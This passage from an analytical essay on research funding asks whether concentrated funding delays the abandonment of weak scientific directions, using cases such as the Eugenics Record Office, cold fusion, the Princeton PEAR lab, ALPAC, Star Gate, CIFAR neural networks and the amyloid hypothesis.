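Venture firms offer one way to compare the two explanations, because most invest in syndicates but some stop much more readily than others. *Pulling the Plug* (Guler, 2018) found that firms differed in how likely they were to terminate failing investments, and that those better at it performed better in the long run. How firms managed their successes did not explain differences in performance. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf add that more prestigious firms are often more willing to stop. If shared funding determined the outcome, firms in the same industry should have behaved more alike.

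Causation could run the other way, since a successful firm sees better new companies, so it loses less by dropping an old one, and it also risks less by annoying its partners. But Guler's earlier research also links stopping to how a firm is run. Firms with more investment experience and less organisational slack (spare resources) seemed better at ending failures. The link with slack matches the behaviour of the drug companies with little cash, though the two industries are otherwise very different.

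Size also matters, because it affects how important each project is to the funder. In an example from Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, a $30 million fund can spend about $2 million on each company and may have to put in $1 million at the start, half of the company's allocation. A $300 million fund might set aside $15 million per company, so the same $1 million is about 7% of the allocation. The larger fund can let the company fail without much regret, while the smaller one has a reason to help it try a new plan. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf base this partly on their experience with investors, so it is weaker evidence than Guedj and Scharfstein's data. Both suggest that a large funder with many small projects should stop one more easily than a small funder with a few big projects.

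Existing co-investors seem to do little to make projects stop sooner. Alliance partners made almost no difference in Guedj and Scharfstein's data, and syndicate members have reasons to stay together. It may help more if the next payment requires a new investor's agreement, as it did for the drug companies with little cash, because a new investor has no past decision to defend. A dominant funder could create a similar check internally by having staff who did not choose the original grant decide on renewals, or by making old directions compete with new proposals for the same budget.

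On this evidence, the stopping rule explains more about when projects end than the number of funders does. The rule covers who decides, what that person loses by stopping, and whether continuing requires new money from someone else. The conclusion is provisional because none of these studies compares different numbers of funders under the same rule, and in all of them the decision-maker eventually learns from a market or a clinical trial whether the project worked. A research funder may go decades without such a clear result. The number of funders could matter more in that situation, since another funder's refusal may be the only sign that something is wrong.

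## Fields that a patron kept alive after the evidence turned

In three well-known cases, patrons paid for research long after most scientists had rejected it. The Carnegie Institution kept open a eugenics office on Long Island, Toyota supported a cold fusion laboratory in France, and private donors paid for a parapsychology laboratory at Princeton. But a patron that stops late does not necessarily hold back a whole field. If other scientists had already moved on, the patron kept only a small group going. To tell whether it did more, we have to look at what people it did not fund believed and worked on at the time.

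### The Eugenics Record Office

Eugenicists wanted to improve the hereditary quality of the population by controlling who had children. Ludmerer's 1972 history *Genetics and American Society* describes the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor as the American movement's national headquarters. Its staff collected hundreds of thousands of family pedigrees and other records, trained caseworkers, and lobbied for sterilisation laws and limits on immigration.

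The biologist Charles Davenport opened the Eugenics Record Office in October 1910 with money from Mary Harriman, the widow of a railway magnate. Her first gift was $10,000, according to Eugenics Archive's *Eugenics Record Office (ERO)*. A note accompanying The New York Times' *Harriman philanthropy to have a board of scientific directors* puts her total over eight years at more than $500,000. John D. Rockefeller also contributed. In January 1918 the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organisation, took over the office and an endowment from Harriman. The office's own notes differ on the size of that endowment. DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (2)* gives $500,000, while DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (6)* implies about half as much.

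David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London, himself a committed eugenicist, had already published a detailed critique in 1913 of American studies of "feeblemindedness", a loose label for low intelligence. Davenport thought a single recessive gene caused it, so a child would have the condition only if both parents passed on the gene. *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) recounts Heron's objections. When two apparently normal parents had a feebleminded child, investigators assumed that both carried the gene, then searched the family history for relatives they could call feebleminded. In effect, they used the theory to produce the data that supported it. Some of their tables did not match the case descriptions, and some of the ratios they claimed as evidence did not fit the theory.

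Davenport kept using the same approach. In 1916 he published pedigrees showing the "inheritance" of pellagra, a disease caused by poor diet, and in 1919 he explained love of the sea as a recessive trait in the families of naval officers. Geneticists objected too. DNALC's *Eugenics Record Office, board of scientific directors and functions* lists Thomas Hunt Morgan as a member of the office's own scientific board. In 1925 Morgan wrote that it was "extravagant" to claim a single gene for such an ill-defined condition, and that bad living conditions could explain much of what the pedigrees showed. Critics therefore stated the problem publicly long before the funding changed.

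Sources disagree about when Carnegie's reviewers delivered their verdict. Allen reports that a committee visited in 1930 and again in 1937. *Statement on Eugenics Research* (Isaacs, 2020), an apology by Carnegie's president, says that a panel found in 1935 that the research lacked scientific merit. An archive's catalogue entry for *Letter (copy) from Dr. L. C. Dunn* (Dunn, 1935) supports 1935 as the date of the decisive review, because it describes Dunn, a geneticist, as a member of the advisory committee in July of that year.

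The reviewers complained that staff were spending too much time and money on "a futile system for indexing" records that hardly anyone used. In *L.C. Dunn letter to President Merriam*, Dunn told Carnegie's president that only the archives were unique. He wrote that unless Carnegie was committed to its own programme in human heredity, researchers already working in other laboratories could probably get much the same results. Carnegie therefore had good reason to think that closing the office would do little harm to science.

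The office nevertheless stayed open for more than four years. Harry Laughlin was its superintendent, and *Box C-4-3*, Truman State University's catalogue of his papers, lists his research report for the year to June 1939. The report's subjects included the "human resources" of Connecticut, immigration, and the inheritance of racing ability in thoroughbred horses. Carnegie stopped the funding on 31 December 1939 and, according to Isaacs, ended its remaining eugenics research by 1944.

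How late this was depends on when one thinks the evidence turned.

| Possible turning point | Time until Carnegie stopped paying |
|---|---|
| Heron's critique, 1913 | About 26 years (22 under Carnegie) |
| Morgan's critique, 1925 | About 14 years |
| First committee visit, 1930 (Allen's date) | About 9 years |
| Advisory committee, July 1935 | 4.5 years |

Even the shortest of these delays is hard to blame on a lack of information, because the critics had already reported directly to the funder.

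The endowment may partly explain why Carnegie kept funding the office. According to the office's closing notes, the income from Harriman's gift covered so much of the cost that the net expense to Carnegie would be "very small". Carnegie had also accepted the gift as a trust, which gave it an obligation to the donor. Its managers did not have to find much new money each year, or explain why eugenics deserved it more than other research did. Drug companies with plenty of cash were in a similar position and were also more likely to continue.

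The research had a net cost of $316,472.69 over 29 years, according to the same notes. This seems to be the gross total of just over $1 million minus the value of the buildings, the endowment and the archives. The archives were valued at about $250,000, although the reviewers doubted that the records would ever be of value. If the archives were worth nothing, the research cost about 1.8 times as much, so a patron that counts past work as an asset can underestimate what a weak direction has cost.

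Allen attributes the closure to the critical report, Davenport's retirement in 1934, and Laughlin's declining health. Politics also mattered. Eugenics Archive describes Laughlin as an increasing embarrassment and says Nazi eugenics doomed the movement. JTA's *Scientists call on state commerce chamber to repudiate report on immigration* reports that a group of scientists publicly accused Laughlin of unethical conduct for giving scientific support to racial myths. So it is hard to say whether Carnegie would have acted on the scientific criticism alone.

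Carnegie's money did not stop geneticists in general from abandoning the idea of one gene per trait. The zoologist Herbert Jennings argued in the 1920s that most knowledgeable geneticists had given it up 10 to 15 years earlier. But research on human heredity suffered. Ludmerer writes that eugenicists had dominated the field from the start, and that its reputation fell with theirs in the late 1920s and 1930s, which held back research. Prolonged support for eugenics thus seems to have contributed to the neglect of sound research on human heredity.

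Eugenics did its greatest harm outside science. By 1931 thirty US states had passed sterilisation laws, and eugenicists' claims had helped to justify the Immigration Restriction Act of 1924. Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* points out that the movement's social programmes continued despite the evidence against them, and that many geneticists, including some who supplied that evidence, supported some form of eugenics at some point. Carnegie gave the movement staff, records and scientific standing, but its money cannot explain the whole delay in abandoning eugenics.

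### Cold fusion after 1989

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to pass an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and they reported more heat than they could explain by chemistry. If they were right, the world had a new and potentially very cheap source of energy.

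Most physicists made up their minds about cold fusion quickly. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Whatever happened to ...?*, David Goodstein of the California Institute of Technology recalled about five weeks of suspended judgement, during which nobody could duplicate the results. In November 1989 a US Department of Energy panel found the evidence unconvincing and advised against a special research programme, but it did not oppose modest grants through the usual channels.

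Some funders kept supporting cold fusion. The state of Utah, where Pons worked, had voted $4.5 million for a research institute in April 1989. The institute closed in 1991, according to *National Cold Fusion Institute*. The following year Pons and Fleischmann moved to France to work for Technova, which The National's *Hotheads debunk cold fusion theory too soon* describes as a subsidiary of Toyota. The caption of Aflo Images' photograph *Cold fusion electrolysis cells under test, 1993* places them a year later at IMRA, a research institute that Toyota sponsored. By then they were claiming 100 times as much energy as in their 1989 experiments. The French laboratory closed in 1998.

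The objections came mainly from outside the laboratory. When Fleischmann told a British science meeting that Technova was paying for the work, the physicist Frank Close dismissed the claim, The Independent reported in *Scientists shown video of 'cold fusion reaction'*. Close did not need Toyota's money, so he could speak freely, but Toyota was spending its own money and could ignore him.

Like Toyota, Japan's government funded cold fusion research. Science Frontiers' *Cold Fusion Not So Hot!* (1997), citing Nature, put the cost of its five-year programme at $25 million, while The Independent reported 2.3 billion yen, or £12.5 million at the time. The government ended its support in March 1998 because the researchers had failed to find any heat from cold fusion. *Cold Fusion Not So Hot!* remarked that American enthusiasts could no longer point to Japan when they asked for more money. A patron's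 support can therefore help a weak direction elsewhere, if others take it as a sign that someone well informed still believes in the work.

Supporters of cold fusion said that conventional fusion researchers attacked the claim so fiercely because billions of dollars of their own funding were at stake. If so, those funding interests might have led scientists to reject cold fusion too quickly in 1989. But Utah and Japan's government had no such reason to want cold fusion to fail, and both gave up on it. A later series of Google-funded tests also found no evidence for it, according to Physics World.

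Toyota seems to have kept a small group going without delaying the wider field, which had lost interest three years before the move to France. Its decision may even have been reasonable at first. If a patron gives cold fusion a 1 in 10,000 chance and values success at $1 trillion, the expected value is $100 million, which easily justifies spending $5 million on a year's work. With a prize this large, when the patron stops depends mostly on how much it lowers its estimate of that chance after each failure. If each failed year halves the chance, the expected value falls to about $3 million after five years, and the patron should stop. But if the patron thinks each failed year lowers the chance by only a tenth, it will keep paying for 29 years.

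### The Princeton laboratory

Robert Jahn, then Princeton's dean of engineering and an expert on jet propulsion, founded the Princeton Engineering Anomalies Research laboratory in 1979 to test whether people could influence machines by thought. It closed in 2007. Participants tried to shift the output of random devices, such as a detector of radioactive decay. In The Daily Princetonian's *Weird science loses its home* (2007), Brenda Dunne, the laboratory's manager, said that tens of millions of events recorded from these devices had shown small but consistent deviations from chance.

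With so much data, even a tiny error can look like a discovery. In 10 million fair coin tosses, the share of heads has a standard error of about 0.016 percentage points, so a result of 50.05% would be more than three standard errors from chance. It might reflect an influence of the mind, but a small flaw in how researchers recorded or selected the runs could produce the same result. Ten million more tosses with the same procedure would make the result look stronger, but other laboratories would have to repeat the experiment to show which explanation was right.

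Jahn's laboratory at Princeton joined researchers in Freiburg and Giessen, in Germany, to try to reproduce its main effect, and in 2000 the three groups reported that they had failed. The laboratory had helped to design the test and publish the result, so its dependence on private patrons had not kept it from checking its own work or reporting a failure. The patrons continued their support, and the laboratory ran for another seven years.

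The PEAR laboratory at Princeton got almost all its money from individuals. Jahn estimated that he raised more than $10 million, according to the Sun Journal, or about $360,000 a year over 28 years. The first and largest gift came from his friend James S. McDonnell, who founded an aircraft company. Science 2.0's *What now ESP Princeton PEAR lab shuts down* also names Laurance Rockefeller and Donald Webster as donors. Princeton gave the laboratory hardly any money, and private gifts allowed Jahn to avoid the peer review that government grants would have required.

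The Flat Hat's *ESP researcher decides to close lab* reports that none of Princeton's 700 professors had helped with the research, and The New York Times' *A Princeton Lab on ESP Plans to Close Its Doors* (2007) describes embarrassed administrators and outraged Nobel laureates. But these critics did not control the laboratory's funding. Jahn announced the closure himself in 2007, without having changed his mind about the results. He said there was no reason to "generate more of the same data" when people would never believe it. The laboratory's closing statement, reposted in *Princeton Engineering Anomalies Research lab closed* (2007), says that its work would continue within a non-profit organisation.

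Parapsychology still has patrons, although the US government ended its own psychic research programme in 1995. The Bial Foundation, which a Portuguese drug company helped to set up in 1994, funds parapsychology and psychophysiology, the study of how mental and bodily processes relate. A parapsychologist may depend heavily on the foundation, because few other funders will consider the subject. But it has little power to keep the wider discipline from rejecting the work, because psychologists in general don't rely on its grants.

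### The cost of having many possible patrons

Cold fusion and the Princeton laboratory are evidence against the idea that a dominant funder slows the abandonment of weak directions, although people often treat them as warnings about wealthy patrons with strong opinions. Neither Toyota in physics nor McDonnell in psychology was a dominant funder. Both directions survived because researchers whom most funders had turned down could still find one who disagreed.

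This is the pattern in the earlier arithmetic based on Sah and Stiglitz, where any funder can keep a direction going alone, and it becomes stronger as the number of possible patrons grows. Suppose each of 50 wealthy patrons has a 5% chance of supporting a particular weak direction. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one supports it is about 92%, compared with 5% if there were only one possible patron. With that many patrons, some small group will therefore survive in almost any direction, however poor the evidence.

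Such a group may cost the wider field very little. The Princeton laboratory's $360,000 a year would have paid for a few researchers elsewhere. If the field has wrongly abandoned a method, as can happen in Zollman's model, the group may also be the only source of new evidence about it. Supporting a few dissenters therefore insures against that mistake, but only if they run tests that could persuade outsiders. Thousands more trials by the same people with the same equipment would add little.

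Eugenics was different because the office at Cold Spring Harbor played a much larger role in its field. It trained the field's caseworkers and stored its data. Its summer courses probably increased the number of people who used its methods, as sponsorship does in Holman and Bruner's model. Carnegie's support may therefore have delayed correction in American research on human heredity, although Dunn's remark that university laboratories could do the work just as well suggests that alternatives existed by 1935.

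Historians remember all three cases because the patrons were so persistent, so the cases cannot show how often patrons persist.

### The dispute over malaria research

In malaria research, the Gates Foundation comes closer to being a dominant funder. If other funders had together kept spending $84 million a year, the low estimate for the late 1990s, the foundation's roughly $150 million would have been 64% of the field's money. Its real share was lower if other funders increased their spending.

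A few people strongly influenced how the Gates Foundation spent its money. The Scientist's *Bill Gates is opening windows on world health* reported that three experts made the key recommendations on about $550 million a year for global health. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine received one grant of $40 million for malaria. The project's co-director said her institution would normally call $1 million to $2 million a large grant.

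Arata Kochi, the malaria chief at the World Health Organization (WHO), accepted in his memorandum that this money was crucial but complained, as McNeil reported in 2008, that it could have "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences." He described leading malaria scientists as a cartel and wrote that independent reviews of research proposals were becoming harder to get. He also thought the foundation's determination to have WHO recommendations follow its favoured research could endanger the agency's policy-making. Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* adds that the memorandum went to the heads of other health agencies, with a request for examples of similar difficulties.

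The complaint about reviewers could be valid even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose an agency picks three qualified experts at random to review a proposal. If 30% of qualified experts hold grants from the foundation, the chance that at least two of the three hold none is 78%. If 70% hold grants, the chance is 22%. The agency can search harder for independent reviewers, but it may have to accept people who know less about malaria. Grant holders may also be willing to criticise each other's work, which would make the problem smaller than these percentages imply.

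The foundation denied that it discouraged outside review, and it had commissioned a review of preventive treatment for infants, which supports the denial. There are other reasons to be cautious about Kochi's account. Foreign Policy Blogs' *Does Gates's Money Buy Too Much Influence?* (2008) suggested that Kochi might be protecting the WHO's authority, but noted that this would not make him wrong. He also disagreed with the foundation about priorities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that he wanted donors to spend more on measures such as mosquito nets and accused the foundation of pressing scientists to follow its approach.

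Kochi's own department could also make mistakes. About two weeks before the memorandum became public, he had told the press that child deaths from malaria had fallen by 50% to 60% in Zambia, Ethiopia and Rwanda. GiveWell's *Malaria “success story” questioned* (2009) quotes the blog Aid Watch, which called the underlying report dubious and complained that Bill and Melinda Gates were still repeating its discredited numbers a year later. On this account, the WHO's malaria chief and the field's largest private donor spread the same error, and a critic outside both organisations challenged it. Both had reason to welcome good news about malaria, so they were poor checks on each other despite their dispute.

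Later events did not settle the argument. The WHO eventually recommended preventive treatment for infants, so the foundation's persistence there looks better than it did in 2008. The foundation also continued to influence research more widely. After Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria in 2007, it put much of its effort into tools that would stop transmission, according to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting*. One was a vaccine that would prevent mosquitoes from passing on the recipient's infection but would not protect the recipient. Such a vaccine is most valuable if eradication is feasible, and in 2008 hardly any experts expected malaria to disappear within a few decades.

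The persistence of malaria does not make research on transmission a weak direction, because the same tools could reduce illness even where eradication fails. Unlike Toyota, the foundation was steering researchers who were still in the mainstream of their field. If it was wrong about eradication, that would have affected the work of many malaria scientists at once.

The evidence is too thin to say that the foundation delayed the correction of malaria research. Critical evidence could still change policy on work the foundation supported, as when WHO advisers withdrew their first recommendation of the infant treatment. Kochi's narrower claim about reviewers would be easier to test. Researchers could compare the scores the foundation's grantees and other experts gave the same proposals, and check which better predicted later trial results. If the grantees consistently overrated projects the foundation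 favoured, the shortage of independent reviewers would have made weak projects harder to abandon.

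## Historical cases that count against the claim

Some patrons have ended weak research directions themselves or paid for tests that produced evidence against those directions. Others have kept funding an unpopular direction that turned out to be right. Readers need these cases to judge whether the patrons of the Eugenics Record Office, Toyota's laboratory and the Princeton laboratory were typical.

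### Machine translation

In the 1950s the US government began paying researchers to write computer programs that would translate Russian scientific papers into English. The National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research* puts total government spending at $19.8 million by 1965, of which the Department of Defense paid 60%, the National Science Foundation 33% and the CIA 7%. These shares give a concentration index of 0.48, or about 2.1 effective funders. The field was closer to having a single funder, because the agencies had set up a joint group to coordinate their programmes. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks the agencies spent only $12 million to $13 million on machine translation research in the United States, since the $19.8 million seems to include a lot of computer equipment and some work on other subjects.

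In October 1963 the Foundation's director asked the National Academy of Sciences, on behalf of all three agencies, to form an advisory committee. The agencies paid $59,000 for it, about 0.3% of what they had spent on the research. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, first met in April 1964. Two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. They understood the work but no longer did it, which may be rare in a field with one funder, though they may also have made up their minds in advance.

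The committee published its findings in *Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966). In one test, people reading Russian physics papers were 21% slower with unedited machine translations than with human ones, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Even after an editor had corrected the machine's output, comprehension was 13% lower. A Georgetown University project had tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, and had also needed editors. The edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. There was also no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 registered and no requests for a full-time translator.

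Victor Yngve, who ran the machine translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the committee that the technology served "no useful purpose" without editing. He was convinced fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but said nobody could guess when. The National Science Foundation, which had already given his project $911,700, awarded him another $294,000 in May 1965, while the committee was still at work. At least one grantee could therefore admit the weakness of his own field to his funder's reviewers and keep his funding.

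The agencies had a practical reason to want an honest answer, because they used translations themselves, whereas Carnegie had no comparable use for its eugenics records. The US Air Force already ran a machine translation service, which took 109 days on average to deliver a document. Outside translators usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words, or 78 days for a 10,000-word document. The committee decided that the agencies had supported most of the research for practical ends, so it had a clear standard for judging the results.

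The research was already shrinking before the report appeared. According to Hutchins, projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan had ended in 1962, Harvard's ended in 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. But few US institutions still had projects by 1967, when a news report in Science (Nelson, 1967) named only Texas, Georgetown and the CIA as examples. If the evidence turned against the research in 1962, when Georgetown's output needed editors, the funders took about four years to reach a public verdict.

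### Whether ALPAC caused a false stop

The committee wanted some of the research to continue. It thought scientists should "press forward undaunted, in the name of science", though not in the hope of better translations soon. Its chairman, John Pierce, proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, which uses computers to study language. The Academy had asked him for a statement because of a fear that people who read only the report would end that research too.

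In the United States, the effect on machine translation lasted much longer than the committee's evidence could justify. Hutchins writes that substantial US funding stopped for some twenty years and that researchers learned to keep quiet about their interest in it. He accepts that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical. He mainly criticises it for considering only the US government's need for translations from Russian and ignoring what businesses might want. The committee also compared translations of unprepared scientific text, some of them produced by experimental systems, with those from a 1954 demonstration whose designers had chosen the sentences.

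ALPAC therefore seems right about the systems of 1966, but the long neglect that followed seems partly a false stop. Hutchins writes in *Machine Translation* that the field revived in the 1980s with new approaches. The Texas project had already restarted in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens, and work had continued in Europe and Japan. This fits the prediction from Zollman's model that when one funder dominates, a revival will usually depend on outside money.

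The success of machine translation today is weaker evidence against the committee than it might seem. Modern systems learn from enormous collections of text, on computers that nobody had in 1966, so more money for the hand-written rules of the 1960s might not have produced these systems any sooner.

### Psychic intelligence

US intelligence agencies also paid for research on remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe places one has not visited, hoping that psychics could spy on foreign sites. The CIA started a programme in 1972 and dropped it in 1977, but other agencies carried on. The Defense Intelligence Agency became directly involved in about 1985 and later called its programme Star Gate. The Federation of American Scientists' *STAR GATE* puts total spending at about $20 million over more than two decades.

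An early negative review had little effect on research into remote viewing. In 1988 a National Research Council panel, working at the request of an army research institute, found little or no support for remote viewing. Mumford, Rose and Goslin (1995), in *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing*, estimate that researchers carried out 50 to 100 more studies after 1986. Some of these were designed to fix the problems the panel had identified.

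Part of the reason was political support. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence FY 1995 GDIP Budget* (1994), a set of answers to senators' questions, shows $2 million for the programme in 1991, which Congress had added, and another $2 million in 1992. It shows no money beyond the cost of ten staff positions in 1990, 1993 or 1994. For 1995, one Senate committee recommended up to $500,000 and another directed the agency to spend that amount. Asked whether it would pay for the programme if money were no object, the agency replied only that an advisory board would examine the programme's objectives. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said in ABC News' *Transcript from Nightline* (1995) that the intelligence agencies had been drawn into the subject by pressure from some members of Congress and their staff, and by reports of Soviet research.

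The decisive review came after Congress asked the CIA to consider taking over the programme. The CIA wanted an outside evaluation first, but the National Research Council refused to do it. According to *Star Gate Review Contract* (1995), an internal CIA memorandum, the psychologist who had led the 1988 study thought it had settled the matter. The CIA turned to the American Institutes for Research, a non-profit organisation. Its president had overseen the council's earlier work, but the evaluators recruited one expert from each side of the dispute: Jessica Utts, a statistician who had written favourably about psychic research, and Ray Hyman, a psychologist and well-known sceptic.

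In a typical experiment, a viewer described a hidden photograph and a judge compared the description with five pictures, one of which was the target. The reviewers agreed that the judge picked the right picture more often than chance would predict, but disagreed about why. The experiments had used the same viewers, judge and photographs, so nobody could separate a psychic ability from a quirk of the judging. The draft summary of American Institutes for Research's *An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program* (1995) said that the experiments had not identified the source of the phenomenon, and the final version, a week later, added "if, indeed, it exists at all".

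The evaluators were much firmer about whether remote viewing was useful. They interviewed seven representatives of agencies that had requested information, three viewers and the programme manager, and found no case in which a viewing had guided an intelligence operation. ABC News heard that agencies had used psychics in about 500 cases and that supporters claimed fewer than a dozen hits, which is under 2.4%. Mumford and colleagues concluded that the agencies should not continue the programme. Utts accepted the laboratory evidence and recommended more experiments on how remote viewing works. So the programme ended because it was useless for spying, without agreement on whether the effect was real.

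It is uncertain how much the evaluation contributed, because the Defense Department had already suspended operations in the spring of 1995, months before the report. The Cold War was also over, and the CIA had no recent decisions of its own to defend. The program ended seven years after the 1988 review and 18 years after the CIA first abandoned it. As with cold fusion, the work continued after one funder's refusal because another was willing to pay for it.

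### A trial of prayer

The John Templeton Foundation, which supports research on religion and science, paid for the largest trial of intercessory prayer (prayer on behalf of someone else). Religion News Service (2006) gives the cost as $2.4 million. *Study of the therapeutic effects of intercessory prayer (STEP)* (Hill, Jain and colleagues, 2002) described the trial's design four years before the results were published, which made it harder to change the question afterwards.

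Benson, Dusek and colleagues (2006), in *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)*, explain that earlier studies had not separated the effect of prayer from the effect of knowing about it. The researchers screened 3,295 heart bypass patients and enrolled 1,802 (American College of Cardiology, *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer*, 2010). They told two groups that strangers might or might not pray for them, and arranged prayers for only one. They told a third group that it would receive prayers. Church groups began praying on the eve of each operation and continued for two weeks (Scientific American, *No Prayer Prescription*).

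*Medicine and Spirituality Research*, a web page by investigator Manoj Jain, reports that about 52% of patients had complications whether or not strangers prayed for them, and that the figure was 59% among patients who knew about the prayers. By a standard calculation, a trial with 600 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points, so the researchers could have missed a smaller benefit, but they saw no sign of one to follow up.

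The foundation risked less by funding this test than the subject suggests. Hill and colleagues wrote that the trial could not determine whether God exists or responds to prayer. A hospital chaplain quoted in Relias Media's *Study says* thought it ethically suspect to study prayer as a medical technique. Someone who shared the foundation's interest in religion could accept the result without giving up anything central. The foundation also funded research on whether patients could pray, meditate or read scripture in hospital, so its wider programme did not depend on strangers' prayers working. A funder is probably more willing to pay for a decisive test when the result cannot undermine the funder's main purpose.

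### Google and cold fusion

From 2015, Google funded about 30 researchers at several universities, a US national laboratory and Google itself to test cold fusion, which most scientists had already abandoned. In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, Berlinguette, Chiang and colleagues (2019) say they were motivated by the possibility that scientists had dismissed the subject too early, which would be a false stop.

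The group packed palladium with hydrogen, heated metal powders in hydrogen, and fired pulses of charged gas at palladium. None of the three approaches produced evidence of cold fusion. Supporters claim that the effect appears only when palladium holds very large amounts of deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and the group found such samples hard to make and keep stable. Their result therefore counts heavily against cold fusion but does not rule out every version of it.

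Google had little to lose from either result. It had not backed Pons and Fleischmann in 1989, and a working source of cheap energy would have been worth far more than the project cost. Unlike Toyota, it chose researchers who had not built their careers on cold fusion. They gained useful measuring equipment and publishable results on metals and hydrogen even though the main search failed. A funder that wants an honest test can set up the project so that a negative result does little harm to the researchers.

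### The patron that was right about neural networks

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme on them under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio also took part. In their 2015 review, *Deep learning*, the three write that most machine learning researchers had given up on neural networks in the late 1990s, and that the CIFAR group revived interest from about 2006. They are describing their own success, but other researchers largely accept the outline of their account.

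The programme's clearest vindication came in 2012, eight years after it began, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used a neural network to win a competition to recognise objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

In 2006 the evidence was much less clear. In *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) tested a new training method on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. It made 125 mistakes, while a leading rival, the support vector machine, made about 140. A difference of about 15 mistakes in 10,000 would not have persuaded a sceptical funder to move its money.

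There were better reasons to think that neural networks differed from remote viewing. The networks already worked on some tasks. By the late 1990s, according to *Deep learning*, a system built by LeCun and his colleagues was reading more than 10% of US cheques. Rival groups could also run their own methods on the same images, so a failure would have been visible to everyone. The dispute was over how much more the networks could do, which depended partly on the faster computers and larger datasets that were coming.

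A careful reviewer could have noticed all this in 2004 and concluded that neural networks were a real method, but not that they would overtake the alternatives. Many competent people judged that the same money would do more good elsewhere, and they may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time. Even the group's supporters were wrong about some of the details. The 2006 training method first trained each layer of a network separately, but researchers later found that they needed this step only when data were scarce.

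CIFAR also had a stopping rule. Its programmes run for limited terms and must pass an outside review before renewal, so it could keep funding a direction without committing to it indefinitely. It was not a dominant funder. The members held grants from other sources, and CIFAR spent its money largely on bringing the members together. Its success is therefore better evidence for having a few unusual funders than for concentrating a field's money in one of them. A dominant funder that shared the majority's view in 2004 could have ended most of the work.

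The case is also famous because it succeeded. If ten funders had each backed a different unpopular direction in 2004 and only one had been right, most people today would have heard of only that one.

### The amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's research has had many funders, yet critics describe it much as Arata Kochi described malaria research. Amyloid is a protein fragment that forms clumps in the brains of people with the disease. *Alzheimer's Disease: The Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* (Hardy and Higgins, 1992) proposed that this build-up sets off the damage, and the idea guided much of the field for three decades. The US National Institutes of Health paid for a large share of the academic research, charities also contributed, and drug companies including Eli Lilly, Roche, Biogen and Eisai paid for most of the big trials.

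In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley published *The maddening saga of how an Alzheimer's 'cabal' thwarted progress toward a cure for decades* in STAT, a health news site. More than two dozen scientists who favored other theories of the disease told her that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis had influenced which papers leading journals published and who won grants and tenure. These scientists had lost out, and some rejected proposals were presumably weak. But their complaint is credible because it matches what Akerlof and Michaillat's model predicts for fields with weak tests.

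Drug companies were free to abandon amyloid because they did not need government grants, and they had reason to because failed trials cost them a great deal of money. Two antibodies against amyloid, bapineuzumab and solanezumab, failed in large trials in 2012, and solanezumab failed again in 2016. Companies dropped individual drugs but kept targeting amyloid. Each failure had a plausible excuse, for example that the drug removed too little amyloid or that treatment began too late. Companies also relied on the same published research and many of the same academic experts as the public funders, so their judgements were far from independent.

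The excuses later turned out to be at least partly right. Newer antibodies clear much more amyloid, and two of them slowed the disease. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck, Swanson et al., 2023) reports a trial in which 1,795 people received lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point severity scale, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points and those on the placebo by 1.66. If decline is steady, treated patients were about as ill after 18 months as untreated ones were after 13. *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (Sims, Zimmer et al., 2023) reports that patients on donanemab worsened by 0.70 points less than those on a placebo, on the same scale.

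Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice the benefit. A common estimate of the smallest meaningful change for someone with mild symptoms is about 1 point, more than either drug achieved on average. Defenders reply that this figure was meant for judging change in one person, not for comparing group averages, and that the benefit may grow with time. The drugs also have serious risks. Scans showed brain swelling in 12.6% of patients on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab, although most of those affected had no symptoms from it.

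Whether amyloid was a weak direction depends on what the money would otherwise have funded. The trials suggest that amyloid contributes to Alzheimer's, but they cannot show that concentrating on it for thirty years was better than spreading the money across inflammation, infection, metabolism and other possible causes. If every funder had abandoned amyloid after the failed trials of 2012, they would probably have missed the first drugs to slow the disease, but they might also have found something better by now.

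Either way, the case counts against the idea that having several funders is enough to make a field drop its favourite theory quickly. The direction lasted through a decade of failed trials, even though public agencies, charities and competing companies were all free to stop funding it.

### Comparing the cases

In these cases, the number of funders does not predict the length of the delay. Carnegie, acting alone, took 4.5 years to follow its advisory committee's advice. Several agencies and Congress kept remote viewing research going for seven years after a negative review, and three agencies took about four years to reach their verdict on machine translation.

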